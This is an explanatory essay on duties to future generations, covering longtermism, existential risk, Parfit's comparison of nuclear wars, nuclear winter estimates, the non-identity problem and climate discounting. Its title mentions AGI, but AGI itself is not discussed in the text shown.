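# Obligations to future generations under existential risk, and the case for precaution about AGI

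## What might be owed to people not yet born

Obligations to future generations are duties that people alive today may have toward people who will or may be born later, including those whose existence depends on what the present generation does. Philosophers began to treat the subject systematically in the 1970s, when nuclear weapons and environmental damage had made it plausible that one generation could ruin the prospects of every later one. The subject also matters for budgets and laws, because protecting later people usually takes resources that people could use now.

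A government with $20 billion to spend could pay for treatment for people who are ill today or build a system for deflecting asteroids. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) cites an estimate that such a system would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. The patients certainly exist, while the asteroid will almost certainly never come, whatever the government does. But if it did, it would kill everyone alive, and nobody would be born after them.

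The usual way to compare a sure benefit with an unlikely one is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. The asteroid system removes a one-in-two-million chance of losing about eight billion people, so among people alive at the time it saves an expected 4,000 or so lives, at a cost of $5 million each. Greaves and colleagues estimate that the best health charities save roughly four lives for every £10,000, which is far more lives for the same money. Also counting the people who might live in later centuries can reverse the ranking. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether to count them and how much weight to give them.

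### The argument in three premises

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters usually argue from three premises, which Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, and 80,000 Hours' *Longtermism*, an essay from a careers-advice organisation, set out in much the same way:

1. Future people count morally.
2. There may be very many of them.
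3. People alive now can affect whether they live, and how well.

Hardly anyone denies that future people count for something. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. It is no excuse that the child wasn't alive when the glass was left. The longtermist argument also requires that future people not count for much less merely because they come later, which rules out all but a very small pure time preference (counting a benefit for less only because of its date). Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and later generations may be richer, but those reasons don't apply to pain. 80,000 Hours calculates that discounting welfare at 3% a year would make one person's suffering today equal to that of 16 trillion people in a thousand years. Most philosophers who have worked on the question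 reject such discounting, though a few defend a small rate.

The premise about numbers is factual, and it depends on how long humanity lasts. The Earth may stay habitable for 500 million years or more. If eight billion people lived in each century of those 500 million years, the total would be forty quadrillion. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that the yearly risk of extinction is high enough that it is sensible to look only a few thousand years ahead. Even over 3,000 years, ten billion people a century would total 300 billion, nearly forty times the present population.

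The third premise looks like the weakest, because most of what anyone does has effects that fade or become impossible to trace within decades. Greaves and colleagues answer with the analogy of a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about unpredictably until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction is such a hole, so a person who makes it less likely changes the far future in a foreseeable way. Other attempts to influence the far future are less reliable. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, points out that many founders of lasting institutions saw them drift toward values the founders never held.

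Even preventing extinction has a large effect on the far future only if humanity then survives for a long time. If the risk of extinction were 10% in every century, for ever, eliminating this century's risk would extend humanity's life by one century on average. That extra century would be worth having, but it would contain far fewer than forty quadrillion lives. Schmidt and Barrett note that estimates that large arguably depend on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period.

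### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form. His paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) distinguishes four ways such a catastrophe could happen. Humanity could die out early. It could survive but never develop much further. It could develop advanced technology but end up in a dismal state that can't be repaired, or it could reach a good position and then ruin it.

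Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone would be too narrow, because some futures in which people survive would be about as bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples: a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation; a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently, with most people living badly; and climate change so extreme that the Earth can support far fewer people from then on. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* compares harms to a single person, putting death in the same class as permanent severe brain injury or a lifetime in prison. In each case the person loses nearly all of the life they could have had. By the same reasoning, a disaster that kills billions is not existential if the survivors recover.

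The broader definition also gives people who disagree about extinction something to agree on. Greaves observes that it is controversial whether early extinction would be very bad, apart from the deaths involved. Someone who doubts that it would be can still regard permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, because real people would live under it.

### Harming the future, securing it, and putting it first

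Debates about future generations often run together three claims that need separate defences.

The most modest claim is that we should not harm future people. This duty is conditional, because it requires only that if there are people in 2150, we have not done things like poison their water. An empty world in 2150 would satisfy it, since there would be nobody to harm. A more demanding claim is that we should make sure there are future people, which makes the empty world itself a failure. A third claim is that the future outweighs the present, so that later people's interests should usually prevail when the two conflict. Someone can believe that humanity ought to continue without believing this. The third claim is close to strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions. Greaves and colleagues defend strong longtermism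 and hold that short-term effects matter mainly for what they lead to later. 80,000 Hours is more cautious. It denies that future generations matter to the exclusion of the present one, and it gives people already alive some extra weight because it is unsure of its moral theory.

The public seems to support avoiding harm to future people and preventing human extinction somewhat more than maximising total well-being. In *Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice*, Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,619 people in seven countries to rate moral principles from 0 to 6. Avoiding harm to future people scored 5.10, not letting our actions end humanity 5.06, and maximising the total well-being of present and future people 4.84. The gaps are small, partly because respondents approved of nearly everything. They were wider when respondents considered a ban on a technology, such as AI, that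 would benefit people now and hurt people later. Asked which arguments for the ban were persuasive, about 36% picked avoiding harm, 33% humanity's survival, and 24% maximising total well-being.

People's concern for future generations also fades with distance in time. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) found that Americans in their samples thought, on average, that collective decisions should consider about nine generations, though answers varied very widely. Concern fell almost to zero after about fifty generations, or 1,250 years. One of the tests behind the fifty-generation figure made people divide 100 points among the generations, which pushes scores for distant generations toward zero whatever people feel. Still, anyone whose concern does stop there cannot think the far future outweighs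 the present, since nearly everyone counted in longtermist calculations lives later than that. In eight further American studies by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025), only about a fifth of participants showed equally high concern for near and distant generations.

However, in a sample of 183 Americans in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78% called human extinction bad, and on average they leaned toward ranking work to prevent it above other areas of government such as health care and education. They may have been thinking of their own children rather than people in the year 5000, and the question did not separate these motives.

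### Two views of what makes an outcome better

The disagreement about securing a future stems from a disagreement about what makes one outcome better than another. On the impersonal view, an outcome can be better because it contains more good lives, even if no one who would exist anyway benefits. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Many who hold this view count only people who already exist or will exist regardless of what we do.

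Suppose a couple could have a child with a happy life but decide not to. On the impersonal view, their decision makes the world slightly worse, other things being equal. On the person-affecting view, nobody has lost anything, because the child never exists. The person-affecting view is closer here to what many people think. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, describes the common belief that creating a person whose well-being would fall within a certain range is, in itself, morally neutral.

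Suppose everyone alive decided, like the couple, not to have children, and lived a long and contented life, after which no people were left. Nobody would be worse off than they chose to be, so a strict person-affecting view gives no reason for regret, but on the impersonal view this could be the greatest loss in history. Many people who sympathised with the couple will find this case harder to dismiss.

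The person-affecting view faces another problem when someone must create one of two people, the first with a wonderful life and the second with a life barely worth living. Creating the first is clearly better, but it is hard to explain why if making a happy person is neither good nor bad. Public policy raises the same problem on a large scale, because big decisions change who is born (the non-identity problem). The impersonal view leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If extra good lives always add value, then a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Neither side has a theory that avoids every bad result. Many on both sides agree, however, that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be nothing but suffering, and that alone gives a person-affecting thinker a reason to care about the far future.

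How the government should spend its $20 billion depends largely on whose lives count. If only people who will exist anyway count, the asteroid system saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, too few to justify funding it over the hospitals. The system may be the better choice if possible later lives count too.

### From a better outcome to a duty

Even if the impersonal view is right and the asteroid system has the better expected outcome, there may be no duty to build it. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond for her football. The passer-by is allowed to refuse, even though the child's joy might outweigh the ruined clothes, but must go in if the child is drowning. They conclude that people must do what is best when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and it requires comparatively little extra personal sacrifice.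 They think that protecting the long-term future meets both conditions.

The comparison with a passer-by who ruins their clothes to rescue someone may fit an individual deciding where to donate, but it fits a government less well. The passer-by gives up their own clothes, whereas a government that moves money from hospitals to asteroid defence sacrifices the health of patients, who may have claims of their own. Schmidt and Barrett point out that the longtermist case needs only a weighty duty to do good, which other duties can override, and not a duty to do the most good possible. This makes the case easier to accept but leaves open how often that duty would outweigh the others.

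Philosophers have offered several grounds for duties to the future, and they do not all support the same conclusion. If the ground is welfare, we should promote good lives whenever they occur, and the number of lives matters a great deal. If it is rights, future people will have claims against serious harm once they exist, but nobody has a right to be born, so rights do little to show that humanity must continue. If it is fairness between generations, each generation should leave its successors a proper share. If it is stewardship, civilisation and the natural world are an inheritance to hand on, which seems to require someone to receive it.

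John Rawls based obligations to future people on fairness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* credits him with the first systematic account of such obligations within a theory of justice. According to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*, his main requirement is that each generation save enough capital to maintain just institutions over time. The required amount does not grow without limit as the number of possible future people rises, so a follower of Rawls can take the future seriously without letting it override the present. Rawls later based the principle on what earlier generations had saved. Pontin, in *The Role of ‘Previous Generations’ in the Just Savings Principle*, considers this an improvement because past people are more tangible than future ones.

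Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, argued that earlier ethics could take humanity's existence for granted, but that modern technological power had made it something people must protect. He proposed a new imperative, addressed more to public policy than to private conduct: act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He held that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently prevailed, so the duty did not depend on adding up happiness. He also thought logic could not prove the duty, because a person can will the present good at the future's expense without contradicting themselves. He wrote that its ground would have to lie in metaphysics, but admitted that he could not say what would supply that ground in a scientific age.

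## Nuclear war: whether losing everyone is far worse than losing almost everyone

Jonas thought that humanity ought to go on but could not say what the duty rested on. The philosopher Derek Parfit came at the same question by way of a comparison. In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) set out three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
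3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Nearly everyone agrees that a nuclear war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, and that one that kills everyone is worse still. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

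Parfit judged the gap between the two wars to be greater than the gap between peace and the first war because he was counting what would come afterwards. If we count only deaths, he was plainly wrong. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more, roughly the population of Germany, so the gap between peace and the first war is 99 times as large. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, he wrote, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If humanity's possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Survivors of the first war could resume that history, whereas the second war would end it.

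He thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would, because extinction would vastly reduce the sum of happiness. So would people who care little about that sum but a great deal about science, art and progress toward a just world, because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. The second group is important to the argument because a person can reject the repugnant conclusion, doubt that extra happy lives make the world better, and still think extinction would destroy most of what matters.

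### What Parfit's ranking depends on

A long future isn't enough to make the second gap greater. Suppose that F people will live later if humanity carries on, that a possible future life has a weight w compared with the life of someone alive now, and that the survivors of the 99% war have a probability p of recovering. Counting losses in present lives, and assuming that peace would secure the future, the two gaps are:

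- from peace to the 99% war: 7.92 billion + (1 − p) × w × F
- from the 99% war to extinction: 0.08 billion + p × w × F

If w is zero, only the deaths count. If recovery is certain and F is 300 billion, the number of future people over another 3,000 years, the second gap is greater as long as a future life counts for more than about 2.6% of a present one. With forty quadrillion future people, a weight of one five-millionth would be enough.

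The comparison also depends on the chance of recovery, which is easier to overlook. If the survivors had a 50% chance of recovering, the 99% war would eliminate half the future's expected value, and the first gap would be greater at any weight and for any number of future people. At a 90% chance, the second gap could never be more than nine times the first. Parfit's "very much greater" therefore holds only if the remaining 1% would almost certainly rebuild. It also requires future lives to be good on balance, because if most of them were miserable, w would be negative and extinction would spare people that misery.

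### How a nuclear war could reach everyone

Blast, fire and radiation could kill hundreds of millions of people in a full-scale war, but most countries would not be targets. The danger to everyone else comes from smoke. Burning cities would send up soot, and some of it would reach the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes soot out of the air. There it would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it, rise further and spread around the globe. The surface would be darker, colder and drier for years, a condition called nuclear winter. Growing seasons would shorten, harvests would fail in the main grain regions, and countries that depend on imported food might find nobody willing to sell it. Most victims of nuclear winter would starve in countries that took no part in the war.

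In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The larger war would put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In 2025 a Penn State team led by Yuning Shi modelled only the maize harvest. In the model, a regional war cut the harvest by 7% and a global war cut it by 80%. Ultraviolet light could reduce it further once the ozone layer was damaged. Switching to varieties that mature quickly in the cold recovered some of the yield.

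The amount of soot is the weak point in all these estimates. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory argued in 2018 that little of the smoke from an India–Pakistan war would reach the stratosphere. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large gaps in knowledge at every step, from how much of a modern city would burn to how societies would respond. A United Nations panel of 21 scientists is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

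Most researchers nevertheless expect survivors. The cooling would be milder in parts of the southern hemisphere, Australia and New Zealand could probably still feed themselves, and most of the soot would fall out of the atmosphere within about a decade. Even if the estimate of five billion deaths is right, more than a billion people would survive, over ten times as many as in Parfit's second outcome. Humanity would go extinct only if something else killed the survivors, such as a pandemic, further wars or a failure to farm. Forecasters usually put the chance of extinction by nuclear war this century well below 1%.

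### Whether anything is lost besides lives

Billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity never goes extinct. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that the key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them, and asks why that should matter. Parfit's two groups each have an answer, and four other accounts give different ones.

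On a person-affecting view limited to people who already exist, the second gap consists only of 80 million deaths. The duty to prevent either war is about as strong as a duty can be, since nearly everyone alive would die, but extinction makes it only about 1% stronger. Someone with this view could even think the two wars about equally bad, if most survivors of the first would freeze and starve. The view runs into trouble when extinction involves no killing, as with the generation that contentedly chose to have no children.

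Contractualism reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal. The political theorist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it would cause pain and death to people who exist, and it would traumatise those who saw it coming. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, since a person who is never born has no complaint.

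Launching either of Parfit's wars would therefore wrong each of its victims terribly. The third outcome has more victims than the second, but nobody in it has a complaint about the missing billion years. The contentedly childless generation would do no wrong. This account covers wrongness, not value, so a contractualist could agree with Parfit that extinction is a much worse outcome and still deny that causing it would be a much greater wrong.

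Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that this conclusion depends on an assumption about merely possible people. One could resist it by saying that creating someone can benefit them, an idea Parfit defended in an appendix to his book. But if the person is never created, nobody has missed the benefit. To count that loss, a contractualist must let someone complain on behalf of a person who never exists, and it is hard to see how that complaint could be personal.

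#### Scheffler: our own projects need successors

Samuel Scheffler asks what the loss of the future would do to people alive now. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) he imagines someone who knows they will live to a normal old age but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more babies are born and nobody dies early. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed in both cases and would lose interest in much of what they do. There would be little point in starting work on a cure for cancer that was fifty years away. Even reading, teaching or composing might seem emptier. If so, the value of our own activities depends on people living after us, most of whom we will never meet.

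On Scheffler's account, a war that kills everyone causes a loss that a war that kills 99% does not. A doctor who survives the 99% war still has a reason to train students, but if everyone dies, the cancer research of the dead comes to nothing. One might object that the dead wouldn't know, and that a sudden war would leave no time for anyone's life to feel pointless. Scheffler's better reply is that a project can fail without anyone finding out.

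However, the argument applies mainly to the near future. The cancer researcher needs perhaps a century of successors, and hardly anyone is discouraged to learn that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that our interests and our love of humanity give us reasons to care about its survival, and he contrasts these reasons with a duty of beneficence. They are strong reasons to avoid extinction in our children's time, but they give much less support to spending heavily for the sake of people in the year 50,000.

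#### Frick: humanity as something to preserve

Johann Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that the happiness of possible people gives us no reason to create them. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that we should sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning value for its own sake. We think of great works of art and natural wonders in the same way. Humanity has language and reason, responds to moral considerations, and makes music and science. The fitting response is to preserve it, which doesn't require having as many people as possible.

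Frick's account also explains why most of us would prefer many trillions of happy lives spread over a very long history to the same number lived all at once, followed by extinction. The utilitarian account doesn't explain this preference, because if the number of happy lives were all that mattered, the second outcome would be no worse.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, objects that Frick's argument slides between humanity and humans. We can respect the Great Sphinx without wanting more Sphinxes because the Sphinx lasts, but humans die. If we must respect the value of individual humans, and doing so doesn't require us to make more of them, then we could respect it fully while the species died out. She suggests that humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if someone keeps planting trees. This seems to me a correction that Frick can accept, since he can say that the forest is what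 has value and that new trees are needed to keep it.

Of the four accounts, Frick's comes closest to a duty to prevent extinction as such. Only the third of Parfit's outcomes destroys humanity, so the second gap includes a loss that the first does not. But Frick doesn't say how much that loss weighs against 7.92 billion deaths, so someone could accept his account and still think, as most people do, that the first gap is greater.

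### How the public ranks the two gaps

Parfit's guess about most people was right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested his comparison on 1,251 British people, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the near-extinction death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which of the two differences was greater.

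The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. In a third, participants read a short text telling them to remember the long-term consequences and explaining that humanity could have a long future after a partial catastrophe but none after extinction. The last version said that if humanity survived, it would recover and enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way. The researchers also gave the first and last versions to 71 people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table shows the percentage in each group who thought the second gap was greater.

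| Version | British | American | Students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die, no prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term consequences stressed | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future promised | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The researchers conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long term. The zebra version supports the claim about victims, though the effect of sterilisation among Americans was too small to be statistically clear. The claim about the long term is partly right, since reminding people of the future roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, although some may have guessed what the reminder was for. But after reading it, half of the British participants and 61% of the Americans still thought the first gap greater. They can't all have forgotten about the future,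 and some presumably think that killing billions of people is worse than preventing others from existing. The final version raised agreement much more, but it made recovery certain and the future wonderful, both of which Parfit's ranking depends on.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people how much preventing extinction should matter, though they did not repeat the comparison of the two gaps. Around two thirds in each country called extinction within a century bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, which is close to the view of Parfit's second group, and a duty to protect future generations. When asked about extinction risk in isolation, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. When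 another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

They also asked how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change Americans' priorities, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain why they don't put preventing extinction first.

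The public's ranking doesn't seem to come from caring only about the near future, either. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, surveyed 1,000 US adults. According to a summary two of them wrote for The Conversation (2026), respondents had some moral concern for people about 28 generations ahead, or 700 years, but guessed that other Americans' concern stopped at 21. At ten billion people per century, 70 billion people would live in those 700 years. If recovery is certain and they count equally with us, that is enough to make the second gap much larger than the first.

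Most people probably don't count future generations equally with people alive today. *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* reports 15 studies in which participants showed less concern for future generations than for present-day groups that already ranked low. This was true even of participants who cared about distant generations as much as near ones. A person can therefore include the people of 2700 in their moral circle and still give them a very small weight, w.

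### When the war leaves survivors

A nuclear war would probably kill far fewer than 99% of people, so it would be closer to Parfit's second outcome than to his third. It would be strange if his argument made such a war seem unimportant. Whether it does depends again on civilization's chances of recovery.

Imagine a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first lowers the chance of a war that kills 80% of humanity from 2% to 1%. The second lowers the chance of a war that kills everyone from 0.02% to 0.01%. Counting only people alive now, the first saves 64 million lives in expectation and the second 800,000. If we also count forty quadrillion future people and assume that survivors always recover, the second saves another four trillion lives in expectation and is far better. But if there is a 1% chance that survivors of the 80% war never recover, the first programme saves the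 same four trillion future lives in expectation, and is better overall because it saves more people alive now. A longtermist who isn't very sure of recovery therefore has nearly as much reason to prevent a large war as to prevent one that kills everyone.

The views differ more over how to prepare in case prevention fails. Seed stores, cold-tolerant crops and plans for feeding people without sunlight would be worth having on every view, because they would save people who are starving. The disagreement is over a refuge built to keep a few thousand people alive. On a person-affecting view, it saves only those people, for money that could probably save more lives elsewhere. For Parfit or Frick, it might prevent all of the further loss that would occur if everyone died rather than almost everyone.

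Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, able to feed themselves but not to rebuild the population, and doubts that this differs from extinction in any way that matters. Frick holds that we have reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state, not in one where it "grimly soldiers on". On both views, a war that left survivors with no prospect of recovery would belong with Parfit's case in which everyone dies, rather than his case in which almost everyone does.

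A nuclear war might leave generations to grow up hungry in a damaged world, an outcome between full recovery and permanent ruin. A strict person-affecting view has difficulty counting their hunger against the war because of the non-identity problem. Cold War arguments about deterrence often asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", that is, whether Americans would be worse off under Soviet domination or after a nuclear war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) objected that this ignored people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Counting future generations makes the war look far worse than the domination. It doesn't settle whether to keep the weapons, because giving them up might make domination more likely and, if deterrence works, war as well.

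## Climate change: duties to later generations in ethics and in court

A warming climate will also leave later generations a damaged world, but slowly, and with much less doubt that people will be there. Warming by itself is very unlikely to end humanity, so the question is mostly what we owe to people who will exist. The harm will last a long time. Most of the carbon dioxide we emit today will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate that 20–35% of it can stay for thousands of years longer. The UN climate panel warned in 2018 that warming of about 1.5–2°C could set off melting in Greenland and Antarctica that would raise the sea by several metres over hundreds or thousands of years.

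Almost everyone thinks the people who will live on those coasts should concern us. Governments have written concern for future generations into treaties and constitutions, and judges have begun to enforce some of these provisions, but it is still surprisingly hard to say whom we harm by changing the climate.

### Conserving or depleting

Parfit imagined a community that must decide whether to conserve certain resources or use them up. In his case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes it, depletion would make the quality of life "slightly higher" for the next two centuries. After that it would be much lower for many centuries, because people would have to find substitutes for what their ancestors had used. Depletion looks plainly wrong, but the following argument seems to show that it wrongs nobody:

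1. The choice affects where people work, how they travel and where they live. It therefore affects who meets whom, and when they have children.
2. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm.
3. These differences spread. After two centuries, nobody alive under depletion would have been born under conservation.
4. People's lives under depletion are hard but worth living. Conservation would not have given those people better lives, because they would never have lived.
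5. Depletion is therefore worse for none of them. If an act can be wrong only by being worse for someone, depletion is not wrong.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if railways and cars had never been invented. The fourth step would fail if depletion made lives not worth living, but few climate forecasts are that bleak for most people. The remaining step to question is the fifth, which assumes the person-affecting view.

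Cutting emissions changes even more about daily life than Parfit's choice does. Suppose a woman is born in 2250 in a river delta that floods every year. If governments had cut emissions faster in the 2020s, some of her ancestors would probably never have met, and she would never have been born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that a responsible environmental choice very probably makes no particular future person better off. In this case, different people would be born, and they would be better off than she would have been.

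Unlike Parfit's case, climate change also harms people who are already alive. A child born this year will be in her seventies in 2100, and she will be the same person whichever energy policy her government adopts next year. Existing moral theories can explain why flooding her home is bad for her. The non-identity problem applies to the harms of later centuries, which include most of the rise in sea level.

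### What could make depletion wrong

Parfit himself (1983) gave up the person-affecting idea. In *Energy policy and the further future*, he proposed an impersonal principle instead: if either of two groups could live, it is worse if the group that lives has the lower quality of life. The woman in the delta has not lost anything, but on this principle the world is worse than if someone with a more comfortable life had lived instead.

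Parfit tested the idea with two medical programmes, of which a health service can afford only one. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition and treat it, which saves 1,000 children from a disability. In the second, they test women before conception and advise those with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. As a result, 1,000 children are born without the disability, in place of 1,000 other children who would have had it. Only the first programme benefits any particular child, but Parfit thought the two were equally worthwhile. Someone who thinks the first should have priority will probably still think the second is worth a good deal of money, and that is enough for climate damage in 2250 to matter.

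The principle is hard to extend to cases where the number of people differs, and climate policy will surely change how many people live. Ranking outcomes by total well-being leads again to the repugnant conclusion. If we use the average instead, it becomes bad to add a happy person whose life is slightly less happy than average. Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, tried to count both the total benefit and the benefit to each person, so that large gains to individuals could outweigh tiny gains spread over a vast population. This treats coming into existence as a benefit, which many defenders of the person-affecting view deny. We would also still have to decide how much each kind of benefit should count.

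A second approach appeals to rights that any future person will hold. Christoph Herrler defends it in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), arguing that we must leave later people able to exercise their human rights, including access to food, water and a safe place to live. The woman in the delta has these rights once she exists, and our emissions help violate them even though she would not otherwise have been born, because a person can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. The philosopher James Woodward gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him.

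Parfit objected that the woman might waive her complaint if she is glad to be alive and knows how she came to exist. I think this objection is the weaker one, since she can be glad to be alive without giving up a claim to clean water, and we cannot ask her. The more serious objection is that human rights set only a minimum. Suppose that people in 2250 would live to 90 in great comfort if we conserved, and to 75 in modest comfort if we depleted, with all their rights respected in both cases. Depletion still seems wrong, and the appeal to rights does not explain why.

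One can also hold that we have duties to whoever exists in the future, regardless of which particular people they are. Caspar Hare imagines a state safety officer who persuades drivers to wear seat belts. Her campaign also changes who drives where and when, so the people who crash the next year are not those who would have crashed without it. Their injuries are milder than the other group's would have been, but she has not spared any of them a worse one. She has still done her job, which was to make things go better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be. If we are responsible in the same way for the people of 2250, we fail in that duty by leaving them a ruined coast.

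This fits how people talk about their great-grandchildren, whom they care about without knowing who they will be. It also explains what is wrong with depletion even when everyone's rights are respected. But the officer's duty comes from her job, and it is less obvious who gave the present generation a similar duty. The idea also gives little guidance on how many people there should be. A policy that halved the population of 2250 and made everyone in it slightly better off would be better for "whoever exists", but it is not clear that we should prefer it.

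A few philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the conclusion that depletion wrongs nobody. For anyone who rejects it, the replies overlap enough to guide climate policy, since all of them imply that warming that leaves people without food or a safe home is wrong. They differ on milder losses of prosperity, which the appeal to rights does not cover, and on population size, which none of them handles satisfactorily.

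### How much a later loss counts

Even if we have a duty to prevent harm 200 years from now, we need to know how much to spend on preventing it. Economists compare costs at different dates by discounting, which means reducing a later sum by a fixed percentage for every year until it arrives. Suppose that emissions today will cause $1 trillion of damage in 200 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that damage is worth about $137 billion today. At 4%, it is worth about $0.4 billion. Spending $100 billion now to prevent the damage would therefore be justified at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

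The rate combines two quite different ideas. One is pure time preference, the discount for lateness alone. The other is that later people will probably be richer, so that an extra dollar will do less for them. A standard formula, named after the economist Frank Ramsey, adds the two together:

discount rate = δ + (η × g)

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

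Most of the argument about discount rates in climate economics goes back to a dispute between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus. Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, set δ at 0.1% because he saw no ethical reason to discount people's welfare by their date of birth. He concluded that strong action would cost about 1% of world output a year, and that inaction would be like losing at least 5% every year forever. Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, used a δ of 1.5% and a higher η. He recommended a modest carbon tax that would rise over the century. When he put Stern's discounting into his own model, the recommended tax rose about tenfold.

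The table applies Stern's and Nordhaus's assumptions to the $1 trillion of damage. It keeps each rate constant for 200 years, which is simpler than either of their methods. The last row combines Stern's rate of pure time preference with Nordhaus's other assumptions.

| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $62 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $22 million |
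| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $320 million |

Removing nearly all of Nordhaus's pure time preference makes the damage count for about 14 times as much, but the result is still only a two-hundredth of Stern's figure. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about wealth. With growth of 2% a year, people in 200 years would be more than fifty times as rich as we are, and it would be odd to ask poor people today to make large sacrifices to save those richer people a little money. Someone can therefore reject pure time preference completely, as most philosophers do, and still discount climate damage steeply.

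The argument from wealth applies only to money, not to lives, since a death is no less bad when the victim is rich. It also relies on averages. A farmer in Bangladesh in 2100 may well be poorer than a German taxpayer today, in which case a dollar moved from the taxpayer to the farmer should count for more than a dollar. And if warming made later people poorer than we are, g would be negative, and their losses would get extra weight under the formula.

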